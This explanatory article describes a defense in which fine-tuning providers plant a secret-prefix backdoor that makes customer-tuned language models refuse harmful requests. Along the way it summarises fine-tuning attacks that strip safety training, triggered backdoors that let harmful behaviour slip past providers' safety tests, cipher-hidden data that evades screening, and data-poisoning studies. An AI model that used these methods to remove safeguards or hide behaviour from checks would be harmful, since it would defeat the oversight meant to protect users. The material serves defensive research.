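# Secret-Trigger Safety Examples in Provider-Run Fine-Tuning

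## How provider-run fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training

Secret-trigger safety examples are a defense for companies that let customers retrain AI language models on their own data. The company adds a few training examples, each containing a hidden string of text, to the customer's data, and later puts the same string in front of every request to the finished model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *BackdoorAlign* after earlier experiments had shown how easily such retraining removes a model's safeguards.

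A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then train it to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples to adapt the finished model to a particular job, such as answering in a company's tone or turning plain questions into database queries.

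### Who does what

In fine-tuning as a service, the provider holds the model's weights, runs the fine-tuning and serves the fine-tuned model. The customer, who may be malicious, uploads the training data and then queries the fine-tuned model.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the usual process. The customer uploads a file of at least 10 example chats (OpenAI suggests starting with 50), picks a base model and starts a job. OpenAI runs the training, which takes minutes or hours, and returns the name of a new model. The customer can then use that name to send the model requests, as with any other OpenAI model, but never receives the weights.

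A request can also contain a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that come before the user's message, such as "You are a polite assistant for a shoe shop". The customer writes the system prompt, but every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can add its own text before the model processes the request.

System prompts matter in training too. Each training example has a system prompt s, a user message u and a target answer a. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for the change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimizes

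Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Training makes each target answer more probable, given the system prompt and message before it. The formula treats good and dangerous answers the same way. Because each answer's probability depends on the text before it, a model can learn to behave differently after different system prompts.

### Three ways to lose the refusals

Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its interface, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). They reported the average rating as the harmfulness score and the share of answers rated 5 as the harmfulness rate.

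The most direct way to remove a model's refusals is to train it on openly harmful examples, which pair harmful requests with compliant answers. Ten of them, costing under $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness score from 1.13 to 4.75. On Llama-2, training on the same ten examples took only five weight updates. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become compliant in general rather than memorizing a few bad answers. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's screening of training data did not flag the examples.

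A customer can get much the same result with data that contains nothing harmful. In the second experiment, ten examples told the model it was an assistant that always obeys and showed it carrying out innocent tasks in that role. Training on these examples got past the models' safeguards, although describing the role in the original models' system prompt did not. This attack depended more on the length of training. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 7.3% after three passes through the data and 87.3% after ten.

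The third way is accidental and needs no attacker. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The effect was smaller, but it appeared in every case.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
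| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 always-obedient examples, ten passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary tasks) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary tasks) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

It is less clear why harmless data has this effect. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The model may partly forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Larger update steps and smaller batches of data generally made the loss of safety worse. Safety was consistently weaker for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories.

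These results come from old models. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Later work suggests that newer models have the same problem, though its size varies a good deal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved versions, made from two base models and two datasets. Safety fell and the safety scores became inconsistent, so any single before-and-after figure is less reliable than it looks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, surveyed the field and ran their own tests on open models. They also found that purely harmless data can compromise a safety-trained model. But the effect of attacks depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size, and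 some attacks that edit weights directly were no longer effective on modern open models. Some of the models in these tests had only 1 to 4 billion weights, so the findings are a weak guide to how much safety a large commercial model would lose.

### A second measure

Wang and colleagues kept the harmfulness score and added the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. This rate depends on how a study detects refusals. They searched each answer for a list of typical refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a successful attack. By that count, even models that had not been fine-tuned had attack success rates of 3.27% (Llama-2) and 5.45% (GPT-3.5 Turbo).

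Harmfulness score and attack success rate can also rank models differently. After training on 100 harmful examples with no defense, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher harmfulness score than Llama-2 (4.86 against 4.68) but a lower attack success rate (75.64% against 94.91%). Presumably some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers contained a phrase from the refusal list. Attack success rates are therefore hard to compare between studies that detect refusals differently.

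### The threat model

Wang and colleagues adopt a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker and a defender can each do. In their model, the customer can upload any training examples and send any requests, but cannot alter the training procedure. The provider controls training and serving, so it can add examples to the training set and text to live requests.

In a policy brief on the 2023 experiments, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning interface is much closer in risk to an open one than policy debates assume. That seems right for attacks, but the defender's position is quite different. A provider that keeps the weights can intervene before, during and after training, and again at every request. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip all of those steps.

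Providers can act earliest by screening the uploaded data, but this is difficult to do well. Qi and colleagues ran several moderation tools on their 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's public tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 examples. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the always-obedient examples.

Detection has since improved. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of benign jobs, it caught 56.2% of malicious ones, including attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher and get past both data screening and safety tests. A provider relying on such an agent alone would still miss more than four in ten attacks of the kind tested. The agent also struggled to detect subtle, unintended safety loss from harmless data.

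### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

OpenAI, whose interface was used in the original experiments, is leaving the market for provider-run fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027, remaining customers cannot start new jobs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including customers' fine-tuned versions, shut down on January 14.

Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft plans to let existing customers fine-tune GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027, and to keep the resulting models running until October of that year. Google offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. The customer supplies the data and can change a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data, while Google trains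 and hosts the model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama 3 models. In February 2026 AWS extended reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from feedback on its answers, to open-weight models from OpenAI and Qwen, according to its notice *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026).

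Some newer services do not fit the threat model. Tinker, from the startup Thinking Machines, handles the computing but gives developers direct control over the training process, according to VentureBeat. A provider that hands over that control has no obvious point at which to add its own examples. Tinker's models include the company's own Inkling, whose full weights are also free to download, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

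The safety checks that providers describe mostly come before a fine-tuned model goes live:

- OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail, according to the safety notes in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. It apparently screens uploads as well. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained of an "unsafe training file" error on data that the customer considered clean.
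- Microsoft screens the data before training and then holds simulated conversations with the finished model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was its newest tunable model, names violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm as the categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds.
- AWS runs automated classifiers on live use of one product line, as it explains in AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

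Microsoft's four categories leave out malware and fraud, two of the areas where Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety the most, but OpenAI's list includes a category for instructions on illicit acts. None of these descriptions mentions adding safety examples to a customer's training data.

### The obvious remedy, and the idea of a backdoor

Adding safety examples is still the natural countermeasure. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal or another safe answer. In plain safety mixing, the provider adds some of these to the customer's data, so that the training run that makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests also trains it to respond to them safely.

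Qi and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into all three kinds of fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This helped each time but never restored the model's original level of safety, even when safety examples were as numerous as harmful ones. They expected this because the original safety training had used human feedback on a large scale, and imitating a few refusals is a weak substitute. Wang and colleagues used plain safety mixing as their baseline and borrowed a technique from computer security to help providers get more out of a small number of safety examples.

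A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Suppose a cooking website fine-tunes a model on a thousand recipe questions with normal answers, plus ten questions that begin with the word "tangerine" and have a limerick for an answer. The resulting model answers normal questions normally, but it answers a new question with a limerick if the question begins with "tangerine". The ten examples have so much influence because every training example that contains the trigger has a limerick for an answer. Wang and colleagues note that in published backdoor attacks, altering about 1% of a large training set can be enough.

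Backdoors are normally a tool for attackers, who can use them to hide harmful behavior from the checks that providers run on finished models. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 safety examples that did not. On ordinary test requests, the model's harmfulness rate was 4.2%, not far above the original 1.8%, so it might well have passed a routine safety test. With the trigger added, the rate was 63.3%. Wang and colleagues instead had the provider plant a backdoor whose trigger makes the model refuse harmful requests.

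## How the defense works, from training data to live requests

The trigger is a secret prefix, a string of random text that the provider puts in front of the system prompt, first in its safety examples and later in every live request. The rest of the fine-tuning job doesn't change.

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a small case. The customer uploads 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' experiments. The provider adds 11 safety examples and a prefix of 150 tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols into which a language model splits text). In *Position*, Li and Kim (2026) repeated this case using the original code. They call the method SafeTrigger and describe some of its settings more fully.

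### Preparing the data

The provider first draws the prefix at random. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) print theirs in full in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, an earlier version of the same paper. It begins "nuevaidge Formula produceÓqa means areasénd" and continues with fragments of English, German, Spanish, Russian and computer code. They used this prefix in all their experiments except those testing other lengths and wordings.

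Next come the safety examples. Wang and colleagues took Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful requests, set aside five from each of the 11 categories for the defense and kept the other 275 for testing. From the 55 they had set aside, they picked one per category:

- illegal activity
- child abuse content
- hate, harassment and violence
- malware
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud and deception
- adult content
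- political campaigning
- privacy violation
- tailored financial advice

The test requests were therefore new to the model but came from the same 11 categories as the safety examples.

Each request also needs a safe answer. Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write all 11 instead of composing them by hand, and a provider could presumably do the same with its own safety-trained model. The answers do more than refuse. One declines to supply a nasty insult, apologizes and offers to suggest something positive instead. In an example that Li and Kim print, a user asks for tricks to exploit tax loopholes. The answer declines to help with anything illegal, then lists lawful ways for a startup to reduce its taxes.

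Every safety example gets the same system prompt as the customer's examples. In the main test, that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant. Make sure you always execute users' instructions." A real customer's file might contain several system prompts, and the provider would then need a rule for choosing among them.

Finally, the provider adds the prefix to the start of the system prompts in the 11 safety examples and leaves the customer's 100 examples unchanged. The prefix is then the only difference between the two groups' system prompts. If all 111 examples had the prefix, the model could not learn to link it to safe answers, because it would also appear before harmful ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the customer's harmful examples may strengthen the link, because they show the model what harmful answers look like when the prefix is absent.

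The table shows two training examples and two live requests. The customer's example is made up, and the other three are based on examples that Wang and colleagues published.

| | System prompt | User message | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's training example | Customer's system prompt | Asks for help with a scam | Gives step-by-step help |
| Provider's safety example | Secret prefix + customer's system prompt | Asks for an example of a nasty insult | Declines and offers something positive |
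| Harmful live request | Secret prefix + customer's system prompt | Asks how to make a bomb at home | Declines |
| Ordinary live request | Secret prefix + customer's system prompt | Asks what happens if a meteorite makes a planet rotate faster | Its days become shorter |

The answers in the two training examples are part of the data, while the fine-tuned model (here GPT-3.5 Turbo) wrote the answers to the two live requests.

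### The training objective

The provider then trains the model on all 111 examples together. As in the earlier formula for fine-tuning, sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are an example's system prompt, user message and target answer. The new symbol, s without a subscript, is the secret prefix. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize

Σ (i = 1 to N) −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ) + Σ (i = N+1 to M) −log p(aᵢ | s‖sᵢ, uᵢ; θ)

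The first sum covers the customer's examples and the second covers the provider's. The other symbols are as follows:

- N is the number of customer examples, here 100.
- M is the total number of examples, here 111, which leaves M − N = 11 safety examples.
- s‖sᵢ is the prefix followed directly by the system prompt.
- p(aᵢ | …; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to answer aᵢ after the text to the right of the bar.

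A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For a safety example whose answer has T tokens,

−log p(aᵢ | s‖sᵢ, uᵢ; θ) = Σ (t = 1 to T) −log p(token t of aᵢ | s‖sᵢ, uᵢ, tokens 1 to t−1 of aᵢ; θ)

A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11.

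Only the answer's tokens count toward the training loss. The prefix, the system prompt and the user's message serve as context, but the model is not trained to predict them. It therefore learns to respond to the prefix without practicing writing it, which is useful because the prefix should stay secret.

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues compare this objective with the one for plain safety mixing, which differs only in having no s in the second sum. They use the same number of safety examples for both methods. According to the project's website, the baseline uses 11 safety examples without the prefix. In plain safety mixing, the model has to learn opposite responses to similar requests that follow the same system prompt. With the prefix, it can fit both sets of examples by making its response depend on whether the prefix is present.

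The training is ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-2, Wang and colleagues updated all of the model's weights using the default settings from Meta's public fine-tuning code. Li and Kim list the original settings as a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 12 examples and five passes through the data. With 111 examples, that is about 10 weight updates per pass and 50 in all.

Only OpenAI could run the training for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Wang and colleagues acted as both the malicious customer and the provider, uploading the combined file through the normal customer interface. They used five passes over the data and a learning rate multiplier of 1. The defense therefore requires control over the training file and the live requests, but no change to the training code. A company that resells fine-tuning through another provider's interface could in principle use it too.

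### Handling live requests

Once the model is in service, the provider's server adds the prefix to every request, harmful or not, so it does not have to detect which requests are harmful. It leaves the customer's system prompt and the user's message unchanged.

The provider puts the prefix in the same position as in training. Chat models use special markers to show where the system prompt begins and ends. In Li and Kim's template, the prefix comes just after the opening marker, followed by a space and the customer's system prompt. If the customer sends no system prompt, the provider could presumably put the prefix there alone, though this would differ slightly from the training data.

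Honest customers' examples train the model on their task without the prefix, but every live request for that task includes it. None of the 11 safety examples pairs the prefix with a harmless request. Wang and colleagues argue that the model should still respond as usual, because the original model did not tend to refuse harmless requests and a few examples are not enough to make it start.

The provider must store the prefix for as long as the model is in service. If the customer fine-tunes the model again, the provider can add the same safety examples to the new data, as Li and Kim did when they tested further training. The method doesn't require a different prefix for each customer, though separate prefixes would limit the damage if one leaked.

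### Choosing the prefix

Wang and colleagues designed the prefix to leave the meaning of the input unchanged and to be hard for customers to guess.

The first rule protects the customer's task. Instructions in the prefix could conflict with the customer's own, but random tokens contain no instructions. They also come before the system prompt, so the customer's text remains intact.

The second rule is there because the customer controls most of the training data. Suppose the prefix were "You are a helpful assistant." A malicious customer could guess this, put the same sentence at the start of harmful training examples, and so weaken the link between the prefix and safe answers. Random tokens make guessing hopeless. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible strings of just ten tokens, and more than 10⁶⁷⁵ of 150. (A customer might still learn the prefix in some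 way other than guessing.)

A ten-token prefix would already be impossible to guess, so the only reason to use a longer one is that it may work better as a trigger. Wang and colleagues tested lengths of 10, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, averaging the attack success rate over five random prefixes at each length. The average fell as the prefix got longer and leveled off at around 150 tokens. Longer prefixes also add computation to every request, so they chose 150.

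The paper does not explain why a longer trigger helps. Perhaps a longer string of unusual tokens makes the input differ more from the customer's examples, so the model can tell the two apart more reliably. The best length may also vary between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 split text into tokens differently, so the same string is probably not 150 tokens long for both.

Wang and colleagues also compared random tokens with two meaningful texts, using Llama 2. The first text was Meta's published default system prompt for Llama 2, which describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and tells it to avoid harmful content. GPT-4 wrote the second, a set of instructions of about 150 tokens on being helpful and harmless. The table gives the results, including how many of the 275 test requests each attack success rate represents. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions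 that the researchers used to check the model's general ability.

| Prefix | Attack success rate | Requests not refused, out of 275 | ARC-Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 random tokens | 3.64% | 10 | 51.88% |
| Llama 2's default system prompt | 7.64% | 21 | 51.88% |
| Safety instructions written by GPT-4 | 7.27% | 20 | 51.62% |

Random tokens did best, which is a little surprising because both alternatives tell the model to behave safely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns random tokens more easily as a trigger because they are so unlike normal text. The customer's system prompt in this test was a plain English description of a helpful assistant, and its first four words matched those of Llama 2's default prompt. The shared opening can't fully explain the Llama 2 prompt's weaker result, because the GPT-4 text starts differently and did about equally well.

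The gap is only 10 or 11 answers and apparently rests on one training run per prefix, so it is weak evidence of a real difference between the prefixes. All three did far better than plain safety mixing, which left 96 of the 275 requests (34.91%) unrefused. Using a prefix seems to matter much more than its wording.

Secrecy is the better argument for random tokens. Llama 2's default prompt is public, so a malicious customer might well try it. A private paragraph of instructions would be harder to guess, but a customer could still try similar wording.

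The test offers less support for the rule about meaning. Accuracy on the science questions was almost the same with all three prefixes, so meaningful text did no visible harm. However, multiple-choice questions cannot show a change in style. For example, the GPT-4 text includes an instruction to use a positive and educational tone, which would not suit a customer who had fine-tuned a model to play a sarcastic character.

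### What it costs

The extra training takes very little time. On a single Nvidia A100, a data-center graphics chip, one pass through the 100 harmful examples took Llama-2 an average of 16.40 seconds. Adding the 11 prefixed safety examples raised the average to 18.77 seconds, a 14% increase that adds about 12 seconds over five passes.

The 11 safety examples made up 10% of the training data in the main test because the customer's file was so small. They should take about as long to process whatever else is in the file. When Wang and colleagues mixed 1,000 ordinary task examples with the 100 harmful ones, the share fell to just under 1%. Li and Kim also give less than 1% as the method's typical overhead, but this is true only if the customer uploads roughly 1,100 examples or more. With the smallest file that OpenAI accepts, 10 examples, the safety examples would outnumber the customer's own.

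Preparing the safety examples is also cheap. A provider can write them once and use them for many customers, changing only the system prompts.

The larger cost comes from live requests, because the prefix adds 150 input tokens to each one. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, it would add $150 per million requests. Training on 11 safety examples for five passes involves only 8,250 prefix tokens, as many as 55 live requests.

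How much this matters depends on the length of the requests. The prefix adds 15% to a request with 1,000 input tokens, but it makes the input for a 50-token question four times as long. It also takes up nearly 4% of Llama-2's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, which is 4,096 tokens. Newer models have much larger windows.

A provider can avoid much of the extra processing on live requests by processing the prefix once for each fine-tuned model, then storing and reusing the result. This works because the prefix is always the same and always comes first. Providers already use this technique, called prompt caching, for long system prompts. The model still has to refer back to the stored tokens as it writes each answer, which takes some memory and computation. The provider also needs to be careful with billing, because if the reported token counts include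 the prefix, customers can see that something is adding 150 tokens to every request.

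## Why a few safety examples are enough

Wang and colleagues measured how many plain safety examples it takes to match the effect of 11 examples with the prefix. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat and the usual 100 harmful examples, they increased the number of plain examples from 11 to 300 and recorded the attack success rate each time.

| Safety examples added | Share of training data | Attack success rate | Requests not refused, out of 275 |
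|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.91% | 261 |
| 11, plain | 9.9% | 34.91% | 96 |
| 100, plain | 50% | 33.09% | 91 |
| 200, plain | 66.7% | 9.82% | 27 |
| 300, plain | 75% | 4.73% | 13 |
| 11, with the prefix | 9.9% | 3.64% | 10 |

Without the secret prefix, it took 300 safety examples to get close to the same result, about 27 times as many as with the prefix. That was three safety examples for every harmful one. The remaining gap of three answers is too small to mean much.

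The first 11 plain examples cut the number of unrefused requests from 261 to 96, the largest drop between any two neighboring rows. Adding the prefix to those 11 examples removes most of the remaining 96.

The next 89 plain examples made almost no difference, and then the rate fell steeply between 100 and 200. That may be because safety examples start to outnumber harmful ones at 100. The larger sets also had the advantage of longer training. With batches of 12 and five passes, 400 examples take about 170 weight updates, compared with 50 for 111 examples. The figure of 300 comes from one model and one set of harmful data, apparently with a single training run per row, so the same ratio may not hold elsewhere.

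### A counting model

A simple count shows why a prefix could matter this much. Imagine a learner that knows only what is in the training file. When it gets a harmful request, it refuses as often as the file's own answers to harmful requests do. If the file has r refusals and h harmful answers, its chance of refusing is

r / (r + h)

For plain mixing with 11 safety examples, the chance of refusing is 11/111, or 9.9%. Every live request has the prefix, but only 11 training examples do, and all 11 have safe answers. If the learner counts only the training examples with the prefix, the chance of refusing becomes 11/11, or 100%.

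With the prefix, the customer's 100 harmful examples don't affect the calculation, and neither would 10,000. Plain mixing without the prefix would need 26.5 refusals for every harmful answer, or 2,650 safety examples, to leave only 10 of 275 requests unrefused.

This is only an illustration, and its numbers are far from the measured results. It implies that a model trained by plain mixing with 11 examples would refuse only 10% of harmful requests, but the real model refused about 65%. It also implies that plain mixing needs 2,650 examples, when 300 were nearly enough.

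Unlike the imaginary learner, which starts with no habits, Llama-2 had been through extensive safety training. Some of that training must have survived harmful fine-tuning in a form that a little more training could bring back. The undefended model refused only 5% of requests after harmful fine-tuning, but 11 plain examples brought the figure back up to 65%. So few examples can hardly have taught a model from scratch to refuse such a variety of new requests.

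There are four plausible explanations for the prefix's further effect, and they could all be true at once:

- The prefix gives the safe answers a context in which the model never sees a harmful one.
- The model already knows how to refuse and only has to attach this behavior to the prefix.
- Rare tokens are easy to pick out.
- The harmful examples, which lack the prefix, sharpen the contrast.

Only the separate context has strong direct evidence from tests of this defense. The evidence for the other three explanations is weaker or comes from other kinds of backdoor.

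### A context without contrary examples

Wang and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned with prefixed safety examples to one fine-tuned with plain ones, testing each model with and without the prefix in front of the requests.

| Safety examples in training | Attack success rate with the prefix | Without the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 11, with the prefix | 3.64% (10 of 275) | 26.18% (72 of 275) |
| 11, plain | 33.09% (91 of 275) | 34.91% (96 of 275) |

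Adding the prefix barely changed how often the model refused when its safety examples had been mixed in without it, so a string of random tokens does not by itself make Llama-2 refuse. When the model trained with the prefix was tested without it, the number of requests it did not refuse rose from 10 to 72. Training had therefore linked safe answers to the prefix, as it must have if the explanation is correct.

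A slightly richer version of the counting model shows how a separate context helps training. Give each harmful request a refusal score b + wz, where z is 1 if the prefix is present and 0 if it is not, and let the probability of refusal be

1 / (1 + e^−(b + wz))

In plain mixing z is always 0, so b alone has to fit both groups of examples. The best fit is b = ln(11/100) ≈ −2.2, which gives the same 9.9% as before and fits the 11 safety examples badly. With the prefix, training can lower b to fit the harmful examples and raise w to fit the safe ones, so fitting one group well no longer means fitting the other badly.

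A real model could also resolve the conflict by memorizing which kind of answer went with each of the 111 requests, since they are all different. But that would help little with a new request, whereas the prefix appears in front of new requests too.

The link to the prefix is looser than either version of the model implies. Every training example without the prefix had a harmful answer, so a learner that went by the prefix alone would comply with every unprefixed request. The actual model refused 203 of the 275. Compared with no defense, training on the 11 prefixed examples cut the number of unrefused requests by 189 even when the prefix was missing at test time, and putting it back cut the number by another 62. Much of the protection therefore comes from the safety examples themselves, as it does in plain mixing. (Without the prefix, the prefix-trained model even did somewhat better than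 the plainly mixed one, 72 against 96. With apparently one run each, that could be chance.)

### Number of examples or share of the data

If triggered examples form a context of their own, adding other data should not dilute them much. The number of triggered examples should then matter more than their share of the file. Research on malicious backdoors supports this.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger, so that the finished model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but did not work with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250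 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a setup that is close to a mirror image of the defense. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally and comply when three made-up Latin words followed the request. The amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, had little effect on how many triggered examples the backdoor needed. From these runs Souly and colleagues fitted a formula for the success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of triggered examples:

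success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, 80% success takes about 30 triggered examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow with dataset size.

This helps explain why a provider need not add more safety examples as customers' files get bigger, but not why 11 should be enough. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 triggered examples for a success rate above 80% when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface to switch from English to German after a trigger.

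Training settings explain at least part of the difference. In the German test, raising the learning rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20. That test also used each example only once, while Wang and colleagues made five passes through their data, so the prefix appeared 55 times during training. A fair comparison would count these repeated exposures as well as the number of examples.

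Souly and colleagues suspect that a trigger's effect depends on how many successive weight updates include triggered data. If so, the defense should still work well in large files. With 111 examples in shuffled batches of 12, roughly 35 of the 50 updates include at least one safety example. If the customer adds 1,000 ordinary examples, there are about 465 updates, and roughly 50 of them include a safety example. The share of such updates falls from 70% to 11%, but their number rises slightly because the safety examples are less likely to land in the same batch.

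In *Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark of helpful backdoors, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report counts much closer to 11. They trained four open models to show four behaviors when the system prompt contained a trigger: refusing harmful requests, using a set response style, entering a privileged mode for medical questions and giving a fixed statement of who had configured the model. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all four behaviors appeared almost every time after training on as few as 10 to 20 triggered examples. Gemma-2-9B sometimes needed more. They list counts of 10, 50, 100 and 200 for this test, so the low end of the range is based mainly on the runs with 10.

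These results are weaker evidence for the defense than they look. Triggered examples always made up half of each dataset and only their number changed, so the test can't separate the effect of number from the effect of share. In the refusal task, the untriggered half showed the model complying with harmful requests, much as a malicious customer's data would. But 10 triggered examples were mixed with only 10 contrary ones in that task, while Wang and colleagues mixed 11 with 100.

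A backdoor's success rate can also rise sharply once there are enough examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted a backdoor that made a 1.5-billion-weight detector of malicious prompts label them harmless when the trigger was present. The backdoor worked on 1.7% of test prompts with 10 triggered examples and on all of them with 25. Over repeated runs, it worked on an average of 31% with 15 examples and 94% with 24. A 7-billion-weight model needed fewer examples, reaching 58% with five.

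If the defense has a similar threshold, a provider that uses exactly 11 examples could be well above it on one model and below it on another. The comparison with plain mixing can't show whether there is a threshold, because it varies the number of plain examples and keeps the prefixed ones at 11. Adding more prefixed examples would be an easy way to reduce the risk of falling below it.

### A behavior the model already has

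Wang and colleagues argue that the link between the secret prefix and refusing is easy to learn because the original model already refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning has to preserve that behavior and tie it to the prefix, which should take less data than teaching the model something new.

Refusals recovered from 5% to 65% with 11 plain examples. This result and the behavior of the prefix-trained model without its prefix both suggest that the ability to refuse was still there and that a little training was enough to bring it out.

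Results for other behaviors also show that a few examples are not always enough. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), models never learned a complex new behavior from fewer than 750 triggered examples, even when these made up 49% of the data.

But models may learn refusal from a few examples because it is simple, rather than because it is familiar. In Li and colleagues' *Backdoor4Good* tests, the models had never produced the fixed statement about who configured them, yet some learned it from about as few triggered examples as refusal. A short statement that is always the same is easy to learn even if it is new. Refusals are also fairly uniform, particularly in their opening words, so they might be easy to learn for the same reason.

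One could tell these apart by applying the defense to a model that has never had safety training and seeing how many more examples it needs. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on such a model at all.

### Rare tokens are easy to pick out

For this defense, the only direct evidence on rare tokens is the small advantage of random prefixes over meaningful ones, described earlier.

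Lelle found a larger difference in the same direction. With 25 triggered examples, a trigger containing the rare token "RFC" worked every time, while a trigger twice as long and made mostly of common English words worked 79% of the time, averaged over three runs. The triggers also differed in length and meaning, so rarity may not be the whole reason. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the backdoor depended on the ordinary word "per" at the start of the first trigger and not on "RFC", so including a rare token evidently doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will depend on it.

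There is better support for the general idea in theory. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single training example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks one of two classes according to the sign. The attacker adds one example of size r that points in a random direction. The proof requires that

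r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of training examples.
- R is the largest size that a clean example can have.
- τ is a limit on how closely any clean example lines up with the attacker's direction, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly).
- C is the weight that training puts on fitting the data, as opposed to keeping the classifier's own weights small.

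When τ is above zero, the required size grows with the number of clean examples, because each one can slightly counteract the attacker's. When τ is zero, every term containing n disappears and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, so one example of a fixed size is enough, however much clean data there is. A prefix of random tokens is roughly the textual equivalent of a direction that the customer's data do not use.

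The analogy is limited because text has no obvious counterpart to r, although prefix length might play a similar role. The attacker in the proof can also make the trigger stronger at test time than in training, while the provider uses the same prefix for both.

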